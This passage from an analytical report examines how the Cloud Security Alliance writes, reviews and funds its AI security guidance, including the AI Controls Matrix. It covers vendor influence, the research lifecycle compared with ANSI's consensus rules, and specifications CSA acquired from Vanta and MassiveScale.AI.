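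Coefficient Giving does not sell security products, so it has no obvious way to profit from a particular control, but it does have its own priorities. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks 2024* (2024), published under the funder's former name, records a $713,000 grant for similar work on AI risk frameworks and standards, made through the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's money can therefore shift CSA's attention towards catastrophic risks, and a critic who thinks everyday problems such as data leaks deserve more work could fairly object. Rubrik's interest is narrower and more commercial, because specific wording in the guidance could increase its sales.

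Vendors can still take part in the annex. An expert group writes and tests the controls, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) opened it to qualified outsiders and to the foundation's Executive Advisory Committee, some of whose members come from leading AI developers and cloud providers. These companies understand the systems best, but they may also have to meet the controls. The Rubrik-backed centre is a "stakeholder" in the project, a role CSA has not defined.

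CSA also has a financial interest in the project, which its chief technology officer, Daniele Catteddu, and chief scientific officer, John Yeoh, lead together. A grant paid for the research, but the plan includes training assessors and adding the controls to STAR for AI, which could bring CSA more income from training, licences and membership.

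## How the guidance is written and reviewed, and where vendors can influence it

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Volunteers Q&A*, people can help write CSA's guidance without paying, general technical knowledge is enough, and every working group wants more people. Volunteers join through Circle, CSA's online community, where the groups keep their notes and drafts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Technology and Risk* page explains that volunteers can help write a publication from start to finish, spend 15 minutes commenting on one that is nearly done, or just listen to the calls.

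Groups typically meet online twice a month for about an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance & Compliance* page, for example, lists a call every second Thursday from November 2023 to October 2025. But much of the work happens between calls, which favours people whose employers let them do it in working hours. A vendor whose products the guidance affects has more reason to allow this than a company that will only use the guidance. Volunteers get recognition instead of pay, and can qualify as CSA Research Fellows after 100 hours of work, a publication and two references.

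CSA staff and volunteer co-chairs lead the groups. CSA names two of its analysts as leaders of the AI Safety Working Group. The co-chairs include Ken Huang, chief executive of DistributedApps.ai, which sells training and consulting on the security of generative AI, and Chris Kirschke, a security officer at the supermarket company Albertsons. Buyers of AI therefore have a clearer role in these groups than on the Executive Leadership Council. But Kirschke also advises several security startups on product strategy, according to his CSA biography, so a person's employer doesn't show all of their interests.

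CSA does not always name contributors' employers. The acknowledgements in Huang and Huang (2024), a paper from the working group on organisations' responsibilities for AI, list authors, co-chairs and reviewers by name only. One is Nick Hamilton, presumably the person CSA lists under OpenAI on the Executive Leadership Council. Readers who do not recognise his name cannot tell from the credits that someone from OpenAI probably contributed.

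### From proposal to publication

All CSA research should pass through the six stages in the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Lifecycle* (2026), which CSA released in May 2026:

| Stage | Stated time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1–4 months | Someone submits an idea. CSA's research and executive teams vet it, and the relevant working group reviews it. |
| Approval | 1–4 months | Working group members write a charter or project plan, which CSA's advisory groups review. |
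| Execution | 4–12 months | CSA calls for contributors, and the group writes a first draft. |
| Peer review | 1–3 months | The working group, CSA's advisory councils and the public comment on the draft. |
| Publication | 1 month | CSA edits and designs the document, and its research team gives final approval. |
| Dissemination | Ongoing | CSA promotes the document, credits the volunteers and considers whether to revise it. |

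The stated times add up to between 8 and 24 months from proposal to publication. That is slow for guidance on AI, because the systems can change a lot in two years. The long process gives CSA a reason to accept work that someone else has already written.

CSA calls its research volunteer-driven, but its staff vet ideas at the start and approve the final text. They are therefore the main safeguard against a volunteer who tries to make a document favour their employer's products, though staff salaries come largely from membership fees and event sponsorship.

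### Where members and sponsors come in

Companies can influence a document before drafting begins. CSA may ask corporate members to review a proposal, and "select industry groups" can help evaluate the project plan. A vendor may gain more by getting CSA to take up a subject close to its products than by changing a few sentences in a draft.

In June 2015 the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company CipherCloud announced a working group on cloud access security brokers, tools that enforce a company's security rules when its staff use cloud services. CipherCloud sold such tools. The group aimed to standardise good practice in a young market, which could help buyers compare products. It also gave CipherCloud an early say in what counted as good practice.

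CSA brings in sponsors of individual publications much later. It draws up a sponsorship proposal at the end of the peer review stage, after the step for incorporating comments, and finalises the agreement during publication. The late timing gives some protection, since the main arguments should be settled by then. But the research team also gives its final approval during publication, so CSA can still change the wording while agreeing terms with a sponsor. The lifecycle has no rule against a sponsor asking for changes. Staff may also know much earlier which subjects are likely to attract a sponsor. CSA's low research income suggests that such deals were rare or cheap in 2024.

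Surveys carry a different risk, because a company that helps choose the questions can influence the findings before anyone drafts a report. CSA has invited its volunteers to take a "CSA and Google enterprise AI Survey". The name shows that Google was involved, but not whether it paid for the survey or helped choose the questions.

Accurate survey findings can also serve a vendor's interests. SecurityBrief UK's *Cloud Security Alliance stories* includes an article on research by Tenable, which sells tools for finding known weaknesses in computer systems. According to the summary, 89% of organisations are piloting AI, 78% neglect core data security, and the resulting breaches come largely from known vulnerabilities. The last finding could well be true, and it also gives organisations a good reason to buy Tenable's products. The article is listed under the CSA heading, which suggests that CSA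 had some part in the research, but the summary credits only Tenable.

### What CSA means by consensus and peer review

CSA responds to concerns about vendor influence by pointing to its open process. Anyone can join a group, the public can comment on drafts, and the organization's *CSA Research* page calls the results "both vendor-neutral and consensus driven". These safeguards are real because a vendor cannot easily keep a rival or a customer out of a group, and people who would notice a one-sided draft can comment on it.

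In the lifecycle, CSA uses "consensus" only to describe how it chooses which proposals to pursue. The lifecycle sets no vote on the finished text, no minimum number of participants and no route of appeal, and it does not ask contributors to disclose conflicts of interest. Working groups also have charters, such as CSA's *AI Controls Framework Working Group Charter 2024* (2024), which could add their own rules.

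CSA's peer review also differs from the academic kind. At a journal, an editor usually picks a few specialists who have no stake in the paper, and they advise on whether to publish it. In CSA's open review, the reviewers choose themselves. They can suggest changes, but under the lifecycle they cannot stop publication. CSA allows at least a week to compile and consider the comments, and it does not commit to publishing them or explaining why it rejected any. Open review is good at catching errors and impractical advice, partly because it reaches people who run these systems. It protects less well against bias, because the people with the most at stake have the most reason to comment.

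The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write US standards, has much more detailed rules. ANSI (2025) applies them to documents that seek approval as American National Standards. They do not bind CSA's guidance, but they are a useful comparison because they deal with the same problem of companies helping to write rules that affect them:

| Subject | CSA's lifecycle and volunteer rules | ANSI's requirements |
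|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Open to anyone, free of charge | Open to anyone directly and materially affected, with no undue financial barriers |
| Balance | No limit on any group of interests | Normally no interest group has a majority, or more than a third for safety-related standards |
| Agreement | Consensus when choosing proposals | A vote on the text; for example, most members vote and two thirds of those voting approve |
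| Objections | CSA compiles and deliberates on feedback | Each objector gets a written answer with reasons |
| Appeals | None mentioned | An impartial procedure for complaints about the process |
| Interests | No disclosure mentioned | Members' affiliations and interest groups available on request; outside funding disclosed |

CSA does well on participation, but its rules for handling disagreement are weaker than ANSI's. Suppose 20 reviewers from AI developers want a control to be the customer's responsibility, and three reviewers from customers object. Under ANSI's rules, the organisation would have to sort the voting members into groups such as producers and users, try to correct any imbalance between them, and give the three objectors its reasons in writing. Under CSA's lifecycle, the working group and staff could reach the same result without having to count who was on each side or explain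 the decision.

ANSI's rules don't guarantee fairness either. ANSI checks whether one interest dominated the work only if an affected party complains in writing, and a group that lacks balance has to look for more participants but doesn't have to find them. Following the rules also takes time and staff, probably more than a short advisory paper would justify. The case for them is stronger for the AI Controls Matrix, because companies earn a public certification against it.

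### How volunteers drafted the AI Controls Matrix

The matrix went through roughly the process CSA later described in the lifecycle. CSA released the working group's charter on 21 March 2024. On 3 January 2025, *CSA's AI Controls Matrix is waiting for Peer Review Comments!* (Bregkou, 2025) invited experts to comment on the draft. A copy of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls* page gives 28 March as the closing date, so the public had about 12 weeks to comment. That is longer than the 60 days ANSI requires when an interested party in a World Trade Organization member country requests a 60-day period. CSA published the first version on 10 July 2025, nearly 16 months after the charter.

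None of the group's leaders was listed as working for a large AI developer. Two were CSA employees, Marina Bregkou and Daniele Catteddu. Of the four volunteer co-chairs, Marco Capotondi came from Italy's national cybersecurity agency and Ken Huang from DistributedApps.ai. CSA gave no employer for the other two, Siah Burke and Alessandro Greco. Huang's business could benefit from demand for AI security advice, but a developer would have a much stronger interest in avoiding a costly control. Huang also helped lead CSA's work on organisational responsibilities, so he has a good deal of influence over its AI guidance.

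Vendors contributed to the guidance. Precize's *Cloud Security Alliance's brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)* announced that CSA had named the company, a security vendor, as a contributor. CSA had earlier partnered with Whistic, which would support the initiative with a focus on extending CSA's STAR certification to AI. Whistic sells software for assessing supplier risk, so it gains if more buyers ask suppliers for standard answers.

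Vendors have most to gain from influencing who must carry out each control. In the summer of 2025, CSA asked for public comments by 6 August on its guidelines for implementing the matrix. On its *AICM Implementation Guideline* page, it invited reviewers to suggest changes that reflect how responsibilities shift between providers and customers. Providers could use the review to pass difficult tasks on to customers, although they also know best what they can control. Customers could argue against such changes if they had the time and expertise.

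Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, called the matrix "consensus-based" and "vendor-agnostic". He used "consensus-based" to mean collaborative industry input, which is a lower bar than a vote, and "vendor-agnostic" to mean that the matrix applies to all AI platforms and providers. Such a matrix could still favour providers over their customers, so the label "vendor-agnostic" does not show whether vendors influenced it.

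Responsibility for the matrix has since shifted. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Compliance Automation Revolution Working Group* page lists the questionnaire and guidelines for version 1.1, released in mid-2026, among that group's latest work. It lists two CSA employees, Catteddu and Eleftherios Skoutaris, as the group's leaders. CSA founded the wider programme of the same name with Google, Oracle, Salesforce, Vanta and four other companies, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Transforms IT Compliance and Assurance with Launch of Compliance Automation Revolution*. Google builds AI models that the matrix covers, and Vanta sells software that automates compliance work. The fact that they helped found the programme does not show that they wrote any of version 1.1.

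The audit guidelines deserve as much attention as the controls, because a strict control does little if the guidelines let an auditor accept weak evidence for it. Fewer readers are also likely to check the guidelines. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the assessment and audit material as a more important part of version 1.1 than the additional controls.

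None of these records shows a vendor changing a control in its own favour. But they probably would not show it if it had happened, because CSA credits people and companies without listing the changes they asked for.

### Two specifications that began outside CSA

CSA obtained two agent specifications differently, from Vanta and MassiveScale.AI, and announced them as "strategic acquisitions" in April 2026. Vanta's specification, Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), covers how to secure an agent's actions while it is running, taking account of its context, intent and behaviour as well as the organisation's policy. MassiveScale.AI's, the Agentic Trust Framework, applies zero trust principles to agents.

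Under the lifecycle, CSA approves a plan before volunteers write a draft. These two specifications existed before CSA acquired them, so their creators had probably already made many of the important design choices. CSA did not mention a peer review or a vote on either text when it announced the acquisitions, but it could still hold one before publishing a new version.

Herman Errico, who founded AARM, chairs its working group. Josh Woodruff, who founded MassiveScale.AI, a company in the field, still leads the Agentic Trust Framework. He already had experience of CSA's process as a CSA Research Fellow and co-chair of its Zero Trust Working Group.

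Accepting finished work saves months of drafting on a subject where companies want advice now, and rivals can more easily adopt an open specification under a nonprofit than one that a competitor owns. But later volunteers then have to argue against an existing text, before a chair who helped create it. Vanta is especially well placed, as a corporate member, a founder of CSA's compliance programme and the contributor of AARM. If buyers start to ask for evidence that suppliers follow AARM, Vanta could profit from collecting it, because it sells compliance software. That would give Vanta a commercial reason for contributing AARM, though it would not make AARM a bad specification.

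### When CSA paid for the writing

CSA has also used paid authors. In 2015 it hired Securosis, a security research firm, to write version 4 of its main cloud security guidance. Securosis explained that more than a dozen working groups had supplied material for the previous version, so it had overlaps and gaps and was hard to read. A small team of professional writers could fix this more easily than a large group of volunteers.

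Volunteers could still take part even though the writing was paid work. The Cloud Security Alliance (2015) gave them six weeks to apply and chose whom to accept, whereas its current rule lets anyone join. Securosis planned to collect comments on the old version, the outlines and the first drafts, then hold a final review of a nearly finished text.

It also planned to do the new writing on GitHub, a website that records each change to a document, so that the whole process would be public. Outsiders could then see how the text had changed in response to a comment, which contributor credits for the AI Controls Matrix cannot show, even if they list every contributor's employer.
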